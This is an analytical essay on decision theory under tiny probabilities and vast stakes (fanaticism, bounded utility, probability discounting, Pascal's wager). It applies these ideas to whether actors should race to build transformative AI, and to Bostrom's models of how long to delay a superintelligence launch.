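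The usual defense of maximizing expected value is that it does best in the long run, as gains and losses average out over many gambles. Monton objects that people live only once, and too briefly to repeat a one-in-a-trillion gamble often enough to expect a win. Wilkinson replies that countless people make moral decisions, and that the results could average out across all of them. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, similarly argues that all but the most risk-averse people would want to maximize expected value throughout a long series of decisions. These replies work less well for gambles that risk human extinction, because a loss would end the series.

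A more technical objection uses fanaticism to build a gamble like the St. Petersburg game. A fanatic who values every year of life equally prefers a ½ chance of 3 years to 1 year for certain. They also prefer a ¼ chance of 13 years to 3 years for certain, a ⅛ chance of 105 years to 13 years for certain, and so on without end. A single gamble can combine these chances, paying 3 years with probability ½, 13 years with probability ¼, 105 years with probability ⅛, and so on. The fanatic prefers this gamble to getting any of its possible payoffs for certain. Beckstead and Thomas show that this follows from recklessness in general, even for people who don't maximize expected utility.

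It is strange to prefer a gamble to everything it can yield, and it can also lead to a certain loss. Tarsney imagines three such gambles, which we can think of as tickets:

- The red ticket has the best prizes.
- The blue ticket uses the same coin flips as the red one but always pays less.
- The green ticket uses a separate coin and has the lowest prizes of the three.

Anyone who takes the red ticket may exchange their winnings for the green ticket after seeing the result. The fanatic knows they would always do so, because they prefer the green ticket to any definite number of years. Choosing red would therefore leave them with green, so they take blue instead. But however the coins landed, they could have done better by taking red and keeping the winnings.

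Tarsney considers this a strong objection to fanaticism, though a fanatic can reply that even a perfectly rational person may fare badly in infinite situations. Nobody could offer these tickets, since they need prizes of every finite size. The objection counts against fanaticism as a general rule, but it doesn't settle whether any particular bet on a large finite prize is a mistake.

Beckstead and Thomas also imagine descendants of ours who are nearly sure that an infinite payoff is impossible. If these descendants are reckless, they will probably keep spending almost all their resources looking for one, even though they could build a utopia instead.

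### The cost of a ceiling on utility

Bounded utility avoids these problems but makes people nearly indifferent between outcomes close to the ceiling. Under the same function, applied to dollars, $1 million has a utility of 0.999 and $1 billion has a utility of 0.999999. Someone with $1 million would therefore refuse to risk even a 0.2% chance of ending up with nothing to gain $1 billion. That may be sensible with money, but it seems less sensible with lives, because the billionth person a policy saves wants to live as much as the first.

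Beckstead and Thomas give a more extreme example. Suppose 10 billion years of happy life would take a person very close to the ceiling on utility. One coin toss offers them 10 billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another toss offers 10^80 happy years on heads, and an hour and one second of misery on tails. The extra years add almost no utility, so the person may choose the first toss to avoid one extra second of misery.

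Utility that also has a floor encourages gambling when things are bad. If losses follow the same curve in reverse, losing $1 million is almost as bad as losing $1 billion. Someone about to lose $1 million would then accept a 99.8% chance of losing $1 billion for a 0.2% chance of losing nothing. An official who rates defeat by a rival as almost as bad as human extinction, with both near the floor, would likewise accept a very high risk of extinction for a small chance of avoiding defeat.

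A ceiling on utility doesn't rule out favoring long shots. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose records show an equally happy past, though its historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide past horrors. They compare a policy that would modestly benefit everyone alive if the records are true with one that would benefit only a few people, and only if the conspiracy was real. Someone with bounded utility may choose the second policy, because if the records are true, the world is already so near the ceiling that further benefits add little utility. For the same reason, someone who expects a wonderful future may prefer a tiny reduction in an already small risk of extinction to saving a life for certain.

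Being unsure which theory is right doesn't help either. On one popular view, a person who is 99% confident in bounded utility and 1% confident in unbounded utility should average the two, weighted by confidence. But 1% of something that grows without limit also grows without limit, so this person ends up reckless. They could avoid this by acting on whichever theory they find most likely, but then they would be ignoring the others completely.

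### The cost of ignoring small chances

Small-probability discounting is about as old as the St. Petersburg game. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested it in a 1714 letter, and Monton named it "Nicolausian discounting" after him.

Smith defends ignoring very small probabilities by arguing that nobody can measure probabilities with unlimited precision. Any workable rule must allow some margin of error, so if we may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, we may also ignore those with a probability very close to zero. Wilkinson objects that we could apply the same leniency to the new threshold, then to the one after that, until we could ignore everything. But Wilkinson thinks Smith prefers a reading on which the threshold varies between gambles and, in any gamble with finitely many outcomes, is lower than the probability of the least likely one. On that reading, the rule handles the St. Petersburg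 game, which has infinitely many outcomes, but doesn't prevent fanaticism about ordinary gambles.

A more practical problem with a fixed threshold is that its effect depends on how people divide up a risk. Suppose a company ignores any probability below 1 in 10,000, and its project carries a 5% risk of catastrophe over several years. If the company makes a single decision about the whole project, it takes the 5% seriously. If it makes 1,000 decisions that each carry an equal share of the risk, the risk in each is 1 in 20,000, and the company ignores it every time.

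Within a single decision, a developer that ignores small probabilities can dismiss a total risk of about 5% by dividing it into 1,000 separate ways for the system to fail, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that every version of discounting depends on how one divides up the possibilities. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, which defends discounting, uses the example of seat belts to address the worry that small risks add up over repeated decisions. The chance of dying on one trip may be negligible, but what matters is the risk over all the trips a person will take. This is a good answer for a single driver, but it is harder to apply when many companies and agencies share a risk and nobody is responsible for the total.

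Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better version, which they call tail discounting. It ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extremes, say the worst and best 0.01%, except to break ties. Listing the causes of a catastrophe separately now makes no difference, because they all lead to the same place at the bottom of the ranking.

Tail discounting still gives odd results near its threshold. A chance of creating 10^80 good lives that falls just below the threshold is no better than a chance of creating one good life that lies just above it. Tarsney (2023) points out in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that tail discounting can also be as fanatical as expected value when probabilities are well away from zero and one. Suppose the world has about an even chance of a prize worth 1 million. An action that raises this chance by two in a million has an expected value of 2, and a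 person who discounts only the tails will give up a sure gain of 1 for it. Tarsney thinks nearly every real choice is like this. For example, voters and people working to prevent extinction slightly change a probability that was already well above zero.

Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise way of discounting small probabilities leads either to verdicts much like the fanatic's or to circular preferences, even if the threshold varies with the context. Tarsney credits Petra Kosonen, who wrote an Oxford thesis on tiny probabilities of vast value, with similar observations about tail discounting.

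The circle arises if someone will always accept a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing any number of lives in exchange for saving one more life for certain. Suppose they hold a lottery ticket that will save 5,000 lives whichever of 1,000 equally likely numbers is drawn. The devil offers to add one life to every number's payoff if he can take 1,000 lives from number 1's. They agree, because number 1 has only a 1-in-1,000 chance of being drawn. He makes the same offer for number 2, and so on. After 1,000 agreements, every number has gained and lost 1,000 lives, so the person has the same ticket as at the start, although they thought every change made it better.

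### A permissive answer

One response to these difficulties is to stop relying on the theory where it gives absurd results. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a blog post inspired by Beckstead and Thomas's paradox, recommends this for enormous values. Barrett similarly compares the theory to classical mechanics, which works for everyday objects but fails at extreme speeds. This response may be enough for someone bargaining with the devil, but a government deciding whether to accept a 5% risk still needs some way to compare its options.

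Tarsney concludes in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* that rationality permits a range of attitudes. A rational person may have any bounded utility function that assigns more utility to better outcomes. They may also have no settled preference between a sure thing and some long shots, as long as their choices over time don't add up to a plan that is clearly worse than another they could have followed. But they cannot rationally be fanatics without limit, because of the problem with the tickets, or reject every small shift in probability, because of the circle.

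This allows very different utility functions. One person's utility could match value exactly up to numbers too long to write down before levelling off, so they would act like a fanatic in every choice they ever faced. Another person's could level off just above the present state of the world. Tarsney acknowledges the worry that such a permissive view gives too little guidance, but thinks that our ignorance about the rest of the universe narrows the range in practice.

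Nobody knows how much good or bad the universe contains apart from what their own choices affect. Tarsney estimates that our uncertainty about past lives on Earth spans a range of value equal to at least billions of human lives. If the range is a billion lives, saving one life for certain brings total value up to a given level only if everything else falls less than one life short of it, which has a chance of roughly one in a billion. A long shot with a vast payoff reaches that level if it succeeds and everything else falls short by any amount up to that payoff.

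If the long shot's chance of success is clearly above one in a billion, and very good and very bad universes are likely enough, the long shot gives a better chance than the alternative of reaching any given level of total value. By stochastic dominance, everyone should then choose it, including people who have bounded utility or discount improbable extremes. These people would make the same choice as someone who maximizes expected value, although they reject doing so as a general rule.

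Below that threshold, people don't have to maximize expected value. For example, a person with no symptoms has some minuscule chance of carrying a disease that could wipe out humanity. Someone who maximizes expected value and thinks the future is astronomically valuable might have to avoid restaurants and wear protective equipment to work every day. Tarsney's view allows people to refuse such precautions.

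The argument also weakens as the guaranteed payoff grows. If background uncertainty has a spread of a trillion lives, a long shot needs only about a one-in-a-trillion chance to beat saving one life, but about a 0.8% chance to beat saving eight billion. When everyone alive is at stake, background uncertainty may therefore not settle the choice even if the long shot has a chance of around one percent. The argument also assumes that value adds up impartially across all lives. A government that counts only its own citizens, or a company that counts only its profits, is uncertain about far less, so the argument may not apply to it at all.

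### Which rules matter at a risk of 5%?

Suppose an actor can either keep a good outcome for certain or take a gamble with a 95% chance of something better and a 5% chance of catastrophe, which has a value of zero. The table shows how four rules treat this choice, and how they treat it when the same risk is split into 1,000 equal parts. The threshold for ignoring probabilities is 0.01%.

| Rule | One decision with a 5% risk | 1,000 decisions with a 0.005% risk each |
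|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Accepts if the prize is at least 5.3% better than the sure outcome | Counts every risk in full |
| Bounded utility | Refuses every prize if the sure outcome already has 95% of the maximum utility | Counts every risk in full |
| Ignoring improbable outcomes | Agrees with expected value, unless someone lists the causes separately | Ignores every risk |
| Tail discounting | Treats the risk as 4.99% | Ignores every risk if it judges each alone, but only the first two if it adds them up |

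For a single decision, only bounded utility can make a substantial difference, and whether it does depends on how close the sure outcome is to the ceiling. Tarsney's view permits many different ceilings, so it permits both answers. Discounting small probabilities matters only when the risk is divided into small enough pieces. If a company approves one model at a time, it might never find a risk above its threshold, even though a regulator who added up the same approvals would find the full 5%.

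## What happens to the argument as the prize grows without limit?

A supporter of racing can answer almost any estimate of the danger by pointing to a bigger prize if the alternative is a sure thing of fixed value, like the wallet in Pascal's mugging. But an actor that holds back in the race for transformative AI still has some chance of winning, and its rival may win safely too, so the value of holding back usually grows with the prize.

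### Why the size of the prize cancels out

Let V be the value of one's own safe victory, which means building transformative AI first without causing a catastrophe. A catastrophe has a value of 0. A safe victory by the rival is worth wV, so w is 1 if the rival's victory would be just as good as one's own and 0 if it would be as bad as a catastrophe. Suppose one of these three outcomes will happen, and racing raises the chance of one's own safe victory by a and the chance of catastrophe by b. The three chances add to 1, so the chance of a safe victory by the rival falls by a + b.

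Racing therefore gains aV and loses (a + b)wV. It is better exactly when

aV > (a + b)wV

Dividing both sides by V and rearranging gives

a(1 − w) > bw

V has dropped out of the condition because doubling it doubles both the gain and the loss from racing. Racing shifts a probability a of winning from the rival to oneself, a gain of 1 − w. It also turns a probability b of a safe rival victory into a probability of catastrophe, a loss of w. Another way to write the condition is that racing is better if w is below a ÷ (a + b).

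Here is an example with invented probabilities.

| Outcome | Hold back | Race |
|---|---|---|
| One's own safe victory | 40% | 60% |
| Rival's safe victory | 50% | 25% |
| Catastrophe | 10% | 15% |

Racing adds 20 points to the chance of winning and 5 points to the chance of catastrophe, so racing is the better choice only if w is below 20 ÷ 25, or 0.8. If w is 0.5, racing is worth 0.725V and holding back is worth 0.65V. If w is 0.9, racing is worth 0.825V and holding back is worth 0.85V. The cutoff is the same whether V is a trillion dollars or a billion years of civilization.

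*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early mathematical model of an AI race, sets the value of a team's own success at 1 and that of a disaster at 0. A team's enmity towards the other teams is 1 − w. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at 1 it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster. In the model, lower enmity always means less risk. The paper suggests reducing enmity, and so raising w, by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects.

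The inequality assumes that a and b are known, but they depend partly on how the rival responds. Tan finds that when each side's choice depends on the other's, the catastrophe can cancel out instead.

### What different people mean by a rival's victory

Standard utility theory offers a way to compare defeat with extinction, which is easy to neglect when calling defeat terrible. Hájek and Jackson describe an imaginary dial that sets the chance of getting the best of three outcomes instead of the worst. As someone turns the dial down, they reach a point where the gamble is exactly as good as getting the middle outcome for certain.

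If the middle outcome is a safe victory by the rival, that setting is w. Someone whose w is 0.8 would be indifferent between a safe victory by the rival and a gamble with an 80% chance of their own safe victory and a 20% chance of catastrophe. Someone with a lower w would accept a higher chance of catastrophe. This table shows how much added risk a person should accept to raise their chance of winning by 20 percentage points.

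| w | Highest acceptable increase in the risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.2 points |
| 0.9 | 2.2 points |
| 0.8 | 5 points |
| 0.5 | 20 points |
| 0.25 | 60 points |
| 0 | No limit |

A nationalist, who counts only the interests of their own country, can have a fairly high w. Catastrophe would kill or disempower their compatriots too, while a dominant rival might leave most of them alive, with access to new medicines. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list what people fear from an authoritarian victor, including an end to free elections and totalitarian control of the population. These would be enormous losses, and a nationalist might reasonably put w at 0.5. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state with a decisive advantage could rule over the others, but that a superintelligence that escaped control might rule instead. The nationalist's w therefore depends on how much better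 they think it would be to live under a foreign government than under an uncontrolled superintelligence.

A company that cares only about its profits has a much lower w. If a competitor's monopoly would bankrupt it, the competitor's safe victory is worth about as little to the company as a catastrophe. Its customers and employees may not care much which company wins, which would put their w close to 1. Racing can therefore be a good bet for the company even when it is a terrible one for nearly everyone else affected.

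An impartial observer gives everyone's interests equal weight, whatever their nationality, but might still prefer an American victory. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention the argument that liberal democracies may be less likely to abuse a decisive advantage. If the observer puts w at 0.9 for the United States, raising the chance of winning by 20 points justifies only about 2 points of added risk. For China, the same observer's w is 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1, because an American victory would be better than a Chinese one. Chinese racing would then be a mistake even if it added no risk. People on both sides may be able to justify racing by national interest, but a single impartial ranking of the two victories can justify it for at most one side.

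Some people think a rival's victory would be as bad as extinction, perhaps because they expect permanent tyranny. Their w is 0, as in winner-take-all models, and they should race at any added risk if racing improves their chance of winning at all. If w is below 0, extinction is better than defeat, and the aim may no longer be to win. At a w of −0.5, it is worth lowering one's own chance of winning by one percentage point and raising the chance of catastrophe by five points to lower the rival's chance of winning by four. Armstrong and colleagues mention teams that hate each other this much but leave them out of their model.

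### When a bigger prize does matter

The prize cancels out only if w stays constant as V grows. Suppose that victory is worth 100 to a country, a safe victory by its rival is worth 80 and catastrophe is worth 0, so that w is 0.8. If the value of its own victory rises to 400 while the other two values stay the same, w falls to 0.2. The country should then accept up to four percentage points of added risk for each percentage point added to its chance of winning, up from a quarter of a point. As the value of its own victory keeps growing, w approaches 0 and racing becomes the better choice at almost any level of risk.

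A supporter of racing therefore needs a prize that only the winner enjoys, such as power over other countries. Cures for disease and the survival of future generations mostly don't qualify, since a rival that built AI safely could provide them too. If such shared benefits make up most of the value, w stays high however large V becomes.

Making catastrophe worse has the opposite effect. If victory is still worth 100 and the rival's victory 80, but catastrophe is worth −1,900, then w is the gap between −1,900 and 80 (1,980) divided by the gap between −1,900 and 100 (2,000), which is 0.99. The country should then accept only 0.2 points of added risk for 20 more points of winning. People who call the prize immense and people who call extinction immeasurably bad are both trying to change w, and the result depends on which of the two gaps grows faster.

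### Finite costs and the option of waiting

Racing also has costs that don't grow with the prize, such as money and near-term harm to users. Let K be the total of these costs. Racing is then better when

V × [a(1 − w) − bw] > K

The next table shows the value of racing minus the value of holding back, using the same 20 points of winning and 5 points of catastrophe, with K set at 1.

| V | If w is 0.5 | If w is 0.8 | If w is 0.9 |
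|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.25 | −1 | −1.25 |
| 100 | +6.5 | −1 | −3.5 |
| 1,000 | +74 | −1 | −26 |

When w is 0.5, racing is better once the prize exceeds about 13 times the cost, and the cost soon becomes trivial as the prize grows further. When w is 0.9, a bigger prize makes racing worse. When w is exactly 0.8, only the cost matters, whatever the size of the prize. As V grows, K becomes negligible relative to V, but the sign of the expression in brackets doesn't change.

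This makes sense of the claim by Sundar Pichai and Mark Zuckerberg that underinvesting is riskier than overinvesting. Wasted capital is a K, and a large enough prize justifies wasting a lot of it if the spending doesn't add to the risk of catastrophe. But large stakes also outweigh the modest benefits of speed, such as a few months of extra revenue.

Large stakes also make mistakes about probability more harmful but no less likely. Suppose a government thinks that racing would add between 10 and 20 percentage points to its chance of winning and between 2 and 10 to the risk of catastrophe. Its cutoff for w could then be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.91. If its own w is 0.7, it can't tell from these estimates whether to race, and it still couldn't if it learned that the prize was ten times larger.

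The discussion so far assumes that somebody builds transformative AI. If the alternative is that nobody ever does, that outcome is worth roughly as much as the present world continuing, which is finite. A large enough V makes this option look nearly as bad as catastrophe, so a growing prize does count against a permanent ban.

A temporary delay is different because the prize is still available afterwards. Suppose both sides agree to wait while researchers make the technology safer. A country then has a 50% chance of winning safely, and its rival has a 45% chance. The remaining 5% covers every disaster, including a war or pandemic during the delay that prevents anyone from ever building AI. Compared with this joint delay, racing in the earlier example adds 10 points to the country's chance of winning and 10 points to the risk of disaster, so the cutoff for w is 0.5. A country with a w of 0.7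 should race if its only alternative is to hold back alone, but should prefer a joint delay to racing.

Waiting may also lose some of the prize. If it loses 1% of V, the cutoff rises from 0.5 to about 0.54, and V still cancels out. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, similarly finds that beyond some point, a better prize no longer shortens the best delay.

### An infinite prize

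If V is infinite, as some supporters of racing might argue, then a 60% chance of winning is no better than a 40% chance, because any chance above zero has infinite expected value, as in Pascal's wager. The rival's victory is also infinitely valuable if w is above zero.

Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, uses this problem to argue that Pascal's conclusion doesn't follow even if all the premises are true. Instead of betting on God, a person could toss a coin and bet on God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is infinity, so this plan has the same expected value. The same is true of betting on God only if one's lottery ticket wins, and even of going for a beer, since there is some chance that the drinker will end up believing in God anyway.

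If the prize is infinitely valuable, every policy with some chance of winning it has the same infinite expected value. This is true of racing, of racing only if a coin lands heads, and even of closing the laboratories, since a later government might reopen them and win. An infinite prize therefore gives a government no reason to choose racing over the other two. If catastrophe is also infinitely bad, any policy with some chance of both outcomes has an expected value of infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

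Even people who think infinite stakes are very unlikely face this problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the wager calls "Pascal's Revenge".

In *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager*, Bradley Monton replies to Hájek that someone who leaves the choice to a die will face it again after an unlucky roll. If rolling was rational before, it still is, and a person who keeps rolling the same die is certain to bet on God eventually. This reply doesn't carry over well to the race, because the rival's victory or a catastrophe may prevent another roll.

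### Would it help to maximize the chance of the prize?

An obvious response is to choose the option with the best chance of the prize. The philosopher George Schlesinger proposed this rule for cases where every option has infinite expected value. Hájek finds the rule plausible but notes that Pascal's argument doesn't include it.

Nick Bostrom's *Infinite Ethics* considers a more general version, which maximizes the probability of an infinite good minus the probability of an infinite evil and uses finite values only to break ties. This table applies both rules to the earlier example, in which racing raises the chance of winning from 40% to 60% and the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 15%.

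| What counts as infinite | Score for holding back | Score for racing | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one's own safe victory | 40 | 60 | Race |
| Any safe victory | 90 | 85 | Hold back |
| Only one's own safe victory, with catastrophe infinitely bad | 30 | 45 | Race |
| Any safe victory, with catastrophe infinitely bad | 80 | 70 | Hold back |

The answer depends on whether a rival's safe victory also counts as an infinite good. If it doesn't, and catastrophe isn't infinitely bad, then w is 0 and the rule treats defeat and extinction as equally worthless. It therefore ranks a 50.1% chance of winning and a 49.9% chance of extinction above a 50% chance of winning and a 50% chance of losing safely. If the rival's victory does count, then w is 1 and the rule values both victories equally, even if one would be far better than the other. The third row corresponds to a w of 0.5, because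 defeat then lies midway between an infinite good and an infinite evil. The rule makes people choose one of these three values regardless of how good the rival's victory would be.

The rule is also extremely fanatical about finite harms. *Infinite Ethics* gives the example of an act that would make an infinite good more likely by a hundred-trillionth of a percentage point but would certainly destroy a million human species across the galaxy, and the rule requires that act. A government that followed the rule would have to accept any finite harm to its own citizens for an equally small increase in the chance of an infinite good.

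The ties disappear if the wager is restated with John Conway's surreal numbers, in which half of an infinite number is smaller than the whole. Hájek shows how to do this. If V is an infinite surreal number, racing is worth (0.6 + 0.25w)V and holding back is worth (0.4 + 0.5w)V. The cutoff for w is 0.8, as it was when V was finite.

Paul Bartha's *Taking Stock of Infinite Value* replaces single utilities with ratios. The formula Hájek and Jackson give for this approach takes how much better each of two outcomes is than a baseline and divides one difference by the other. If the outcomes are a rival's safe victory and one's own, and the baseline is catastrophe, the ratio is w.

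Hájek doubts that such repairs can save Pascal's argument. Salvation is supposed to be the best thing possible, but if half an infinite reward is worth less than the whole, then twice the reward is worth more, and salvation could be improved on. Supporters of racing can accept this more easily, since nobody has to believe that winning is the best thing possible. But they then have to estimate w and the probabilities just as they would for a finite prize.

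### The many-gods objection

An older objection to Pascal is that there may be more than one god. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Denis Diderot's remark that an imam could reason in the same way. To show how easily rival gods multiply, James Cargile imagined, for every real number, a god who likes contemplating that number above all else. Michael Martin used the term "perverse master" for the possibility that a god might punish those who bet on him and reward those who don't. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* point out that the rival could also be a machine that produced infinite pleasure, rather than a god.

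Infinite payoffs are easy to invent both for and against racing. Someone might argue that the first superintelligence will discover how to create infinitely many happy lives, and that hurrying gives it time to do so before a disaster. But a hastily built system might destroy the means of creating those lives, or fill the universe with endless suffering. A future superintelligence might also give infinite rewards only to civilizations that were patient. There is little evidence for any of these stories, and they support opposite policies.

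In *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, Daniel Speyer gives a finite-stakes example of people who think humanity has almost no chance of surviving AI. If they are right about the odds, justifying their work by how bright the future could be would mean reasoning like Pascal.

Defenders of the wager reply that some gods are more probable than others. Schlesinger and William Lycan argue that a perfect being is a simpler hypothesis than a god with odd preferences, and that simplicity is a reason for belief in religion, as it is in science. To use this reply, a defender of racing would need evidence that speed is more likely than care to produce an infinite payoff. *Infinite Ethics* describes a scenario in which our descendants discover physics that lets them create infinitely many people. The essay suggests that the best way to bring this about is to help humanity survive and use its powers well. That may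 favor racing if a rival would misuse the discovery, or restraint if haste is more likely to cause extinction.

*Infinite Ethics* argues that the infinite possibilities on either side cancel out, and can be ignored, only if their probabilities match perfectly, "down to the nineteenth decimal place and beyond." If a vague hunch makes one possibility very slightly more likely than its opposite, that hunch outweighs every finite consideration. A government could then race, or refuse to, because of an official's feeling about undiscovered physics.

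Ignoring small probabilities doesn't solve this problem. *Infinite Ethics* points out that the universe is more likely to contain infinite amounts of good and bad than a given nuclear reactor is to melt down, so a probability threshold high enough to exclude infinite values would also exclude reactor accidents. *Infinite Ethics* also considers ignoring every possibility that involves infinite value, however probable. This would usually give sensible advice, but it would be wrong if someone found a reliable way to bring about an infinite good.

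## Does concern for a vast future favor speed or caution?

A joint delay can make transformative AI safer, but it also postpones the benefits. How long a delay is worth accepting depends on whose interests count. On an impersonal view, everyone who might ever live counts, including people who will exist only if humanity survives, while on a person-affecting view only people who exist now count. Nick Bostrom has estimated the losses from delay on both views, in papers 23 years apart, and his estimates differ enormously.

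### Counting everyone who might ever live

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates how many potential lives are lost if humanity delays settling the nearby universe. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has roughly 10^13 stars. Each could power computers that perform 10^42 operations a second, and simulating a human mind takes about 10^17 operations a second, so the supercluster could support 10^38 minds at once. If each lives for about a century, every century of delay means 10^38 fewer lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so this is about 3 × 10^28 lives a second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10^29. A more cautious estimate, which counts only flesh-and-blood people at ten billion to a star, is about 30 trillion lives a second.

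Bostrom concludes from these figures that reducing extinction risk matters more than speed, even though they look like an overwhelming argument for speed. His reason is that delay loses only a little of the future, while extinction loses all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1% of it, and an extra percentage point of extinction risk loses the same amount on average. Bostrom therefore considers a one-point cut in the risk worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The arithmetic is right for any future longer than a billion years in which each year is worth about the same.

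The number of lives per second doesn't affect this comparison, because a larger population increases the losses from delay and from extinction by the same factor. The size of the prize cancels out in the same way when racing and holding back both offer a chance of it. The comparison depends on how long the future lasts. If it lasts a billion years, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion. Writers now mostly use "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from extinction, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*, although the phrase originally meant the loss from delay.

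In practice, delay does more harm by prolonging exposure to other threats than by leaving starlight unused. While people wait, they could be destroyed by a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that a safe superintelligence might have prevented. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Damon Binder that weighs this danger against the safety gained by waiting. If other threats have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year, and the risk from launching AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its current level every year, the first year of waiting removes two percentage points of risk and adds about 0.1. Waiting stops being worthwhile after about 29 years, when the risk from AI is just under 1%. On the impersonal view, a sensible delay might therefore last decades, but not millions of years unless other threats were almost absent.

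In a 2014 talk, *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom guessed that AI should probably arrive "a little bit slower" than it would by default.

This way of thinking can also become fanatical. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström recalls worrying that policymakers might take literally Bostrom's 2013 claim that lowering extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. The claim requires a future of at least 10^16 lives, since one hundred-millionth of 10^16 is 100 million. People with bounded utility can reject it and still favor waiting when each year of delay lowers the risk by a full percentage point.

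### Counting only people now alive

In the 2003 paper, Bostrom already noted that a person-affecting view gives a different answer. On that view, extinction is bad because it cuts existing lives short by about 40 years each. But new technology might extend those lives enormously. Bostrom argued that people who take this possibility seriously must balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

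*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, his 2026 paper, attempts to strike that balance. It begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people have an average of about 40 years left. With it, medicine might keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

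(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400, or about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the cutoff would be 33%. Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for a fatal condition, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will eventually die without such a breakthrough.

The model compares a fixed alternative of 40 years with a payoff that can grow, so it can lead to fanaticism. If life after the launch were also ten times as good, the cutoff would be 99.7%, and a long enough life would justify any risk short of certain death. However, a society that doesn't launch superintelligence today can still launch it later.

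### How long to wait

Bostrom's other models let people choose when to launch. They assume that everyone has a 2.5% (1 in 40) chance of dying each year before the launch, while safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. The table shows the best delay if that risk falls by 10% of its current level each year. Each row adds an assumption to those in the row above.

| What the model counts | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
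|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% a year | No delay | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life twice as good after the launch | No delay | No delay | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Diminishing returns to extra life | No delay | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting means caring less about benefits the further off they are. It makes the distant centuries of a 1,400-year life matter less than the next few decades, which is a reason for people to be more careful with the life they already have. But people lose more by waiting if life would be better after the launch. If the improvement is large enough, discounting favors hurrying, because impatient people want the better life soon.

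Most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it at once. Bostrom accounts for this with an unbounded utility function in which doubling a lifetime makes it only about 1.67 times as valuable. He also tries a bounded function, but chooses its shape so that the expected prize gets people only about a quarter of the way to the upper limit. The results are therefore similar. At a starting risk of 50%, the best delay is 7.4 years with the bounded function and 8.4 years with the unbounded one.

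A lot of risk can remain after the best delay. In the bottom row, the risk at launch is about 18% if it started at 20%, and about 21% if it started at 50% or 80%.

Waiting helps only while the risk is falling at a useful rate. If the risk starts at 95% and only years of life count, the best delay is 16 years when the risk falls by 10% a year, 31 years at 1% and 17 years at 0.1%. (Bostrom's table gives 14.3 years for the 1% case, but his formula gives 31.4.) If the risk falls by 99% a year, one year of waiting is enough, and if it doesn't fall, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately.

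Safety research may speed up once the system exists, because researchers can then study it directly. Bostrom models this as risk falling at a rate of 70% a year for 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. If the risk is 20% when the system is ready, the best pause is 1.3 years, which cuts the risk to about 10%.

If people can also choose how quickly to build the system, the best policy in the model is often to build it quickly and then pause, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, the system is five years away and the initial risk is again 20%. Building it immediately and then pausing brings the launch forward by about four and a half years and adds about one percentage point of risk.

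This result depends on assumed rates of progress that nobody has measured. If researchers can learn most of what they need from today's weaker systems, the case for hurrying to build stronger ones is much weaker. The model also assumes that someone can pause for 1.3 years at the end. Bostrom notes that a developer could use its lead over competitors for such a pause, but that current leads are only a few months.

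The length of the pause can depend on test results. In another model, researchers keep testing the system, and the best policy is to launch sooner if it passes and later if it fails. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average delay from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the delay from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly raises the risk. Testing helps in these ways only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

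Even someone who accepts these models has little reason to race a rival, because a cure for aging is one of the shared benefits that keep w close to 1.

### Why an enormous prize doesn't always mean launching now

If the only choice is to launch now or never, the cutoff approaches 100% as life after the launch gets better. If people can wait, this effect soon levels off. This table again assumes 10% safety progress and 3% discounting, without diminishing returns.

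| Quality of life after the launch | Launch at once if the risk is below | Best delay if the risk is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 15% | 11.3 years |
| Twice as good | 25% | 6.7 years |
| 10 times as good | 32% | 4.1 years |
| 1,000 times as good | 34% | 3.6 years |
| No limit | 34% | 3.6 years |

As the prize grows, the years before the launch become negligible, and only the chance of reaching the life after it matters. At a 50% risk, waiting a year raises the chance of a safe launch from 50% to 55%, a relative increase of 10%. Waiting also reduces the expected value of the prize by about 5.5%, because 2.5% of people die and the rest value a later prize 3% less. The gain exceeds the loss, so waiting is better however good the prize is. At a 20% risk, waiting raises the chance of a safe launch only from 80% to 82%, a relative increase of 2.5%, which is less than the loss, so it's better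 to launch.

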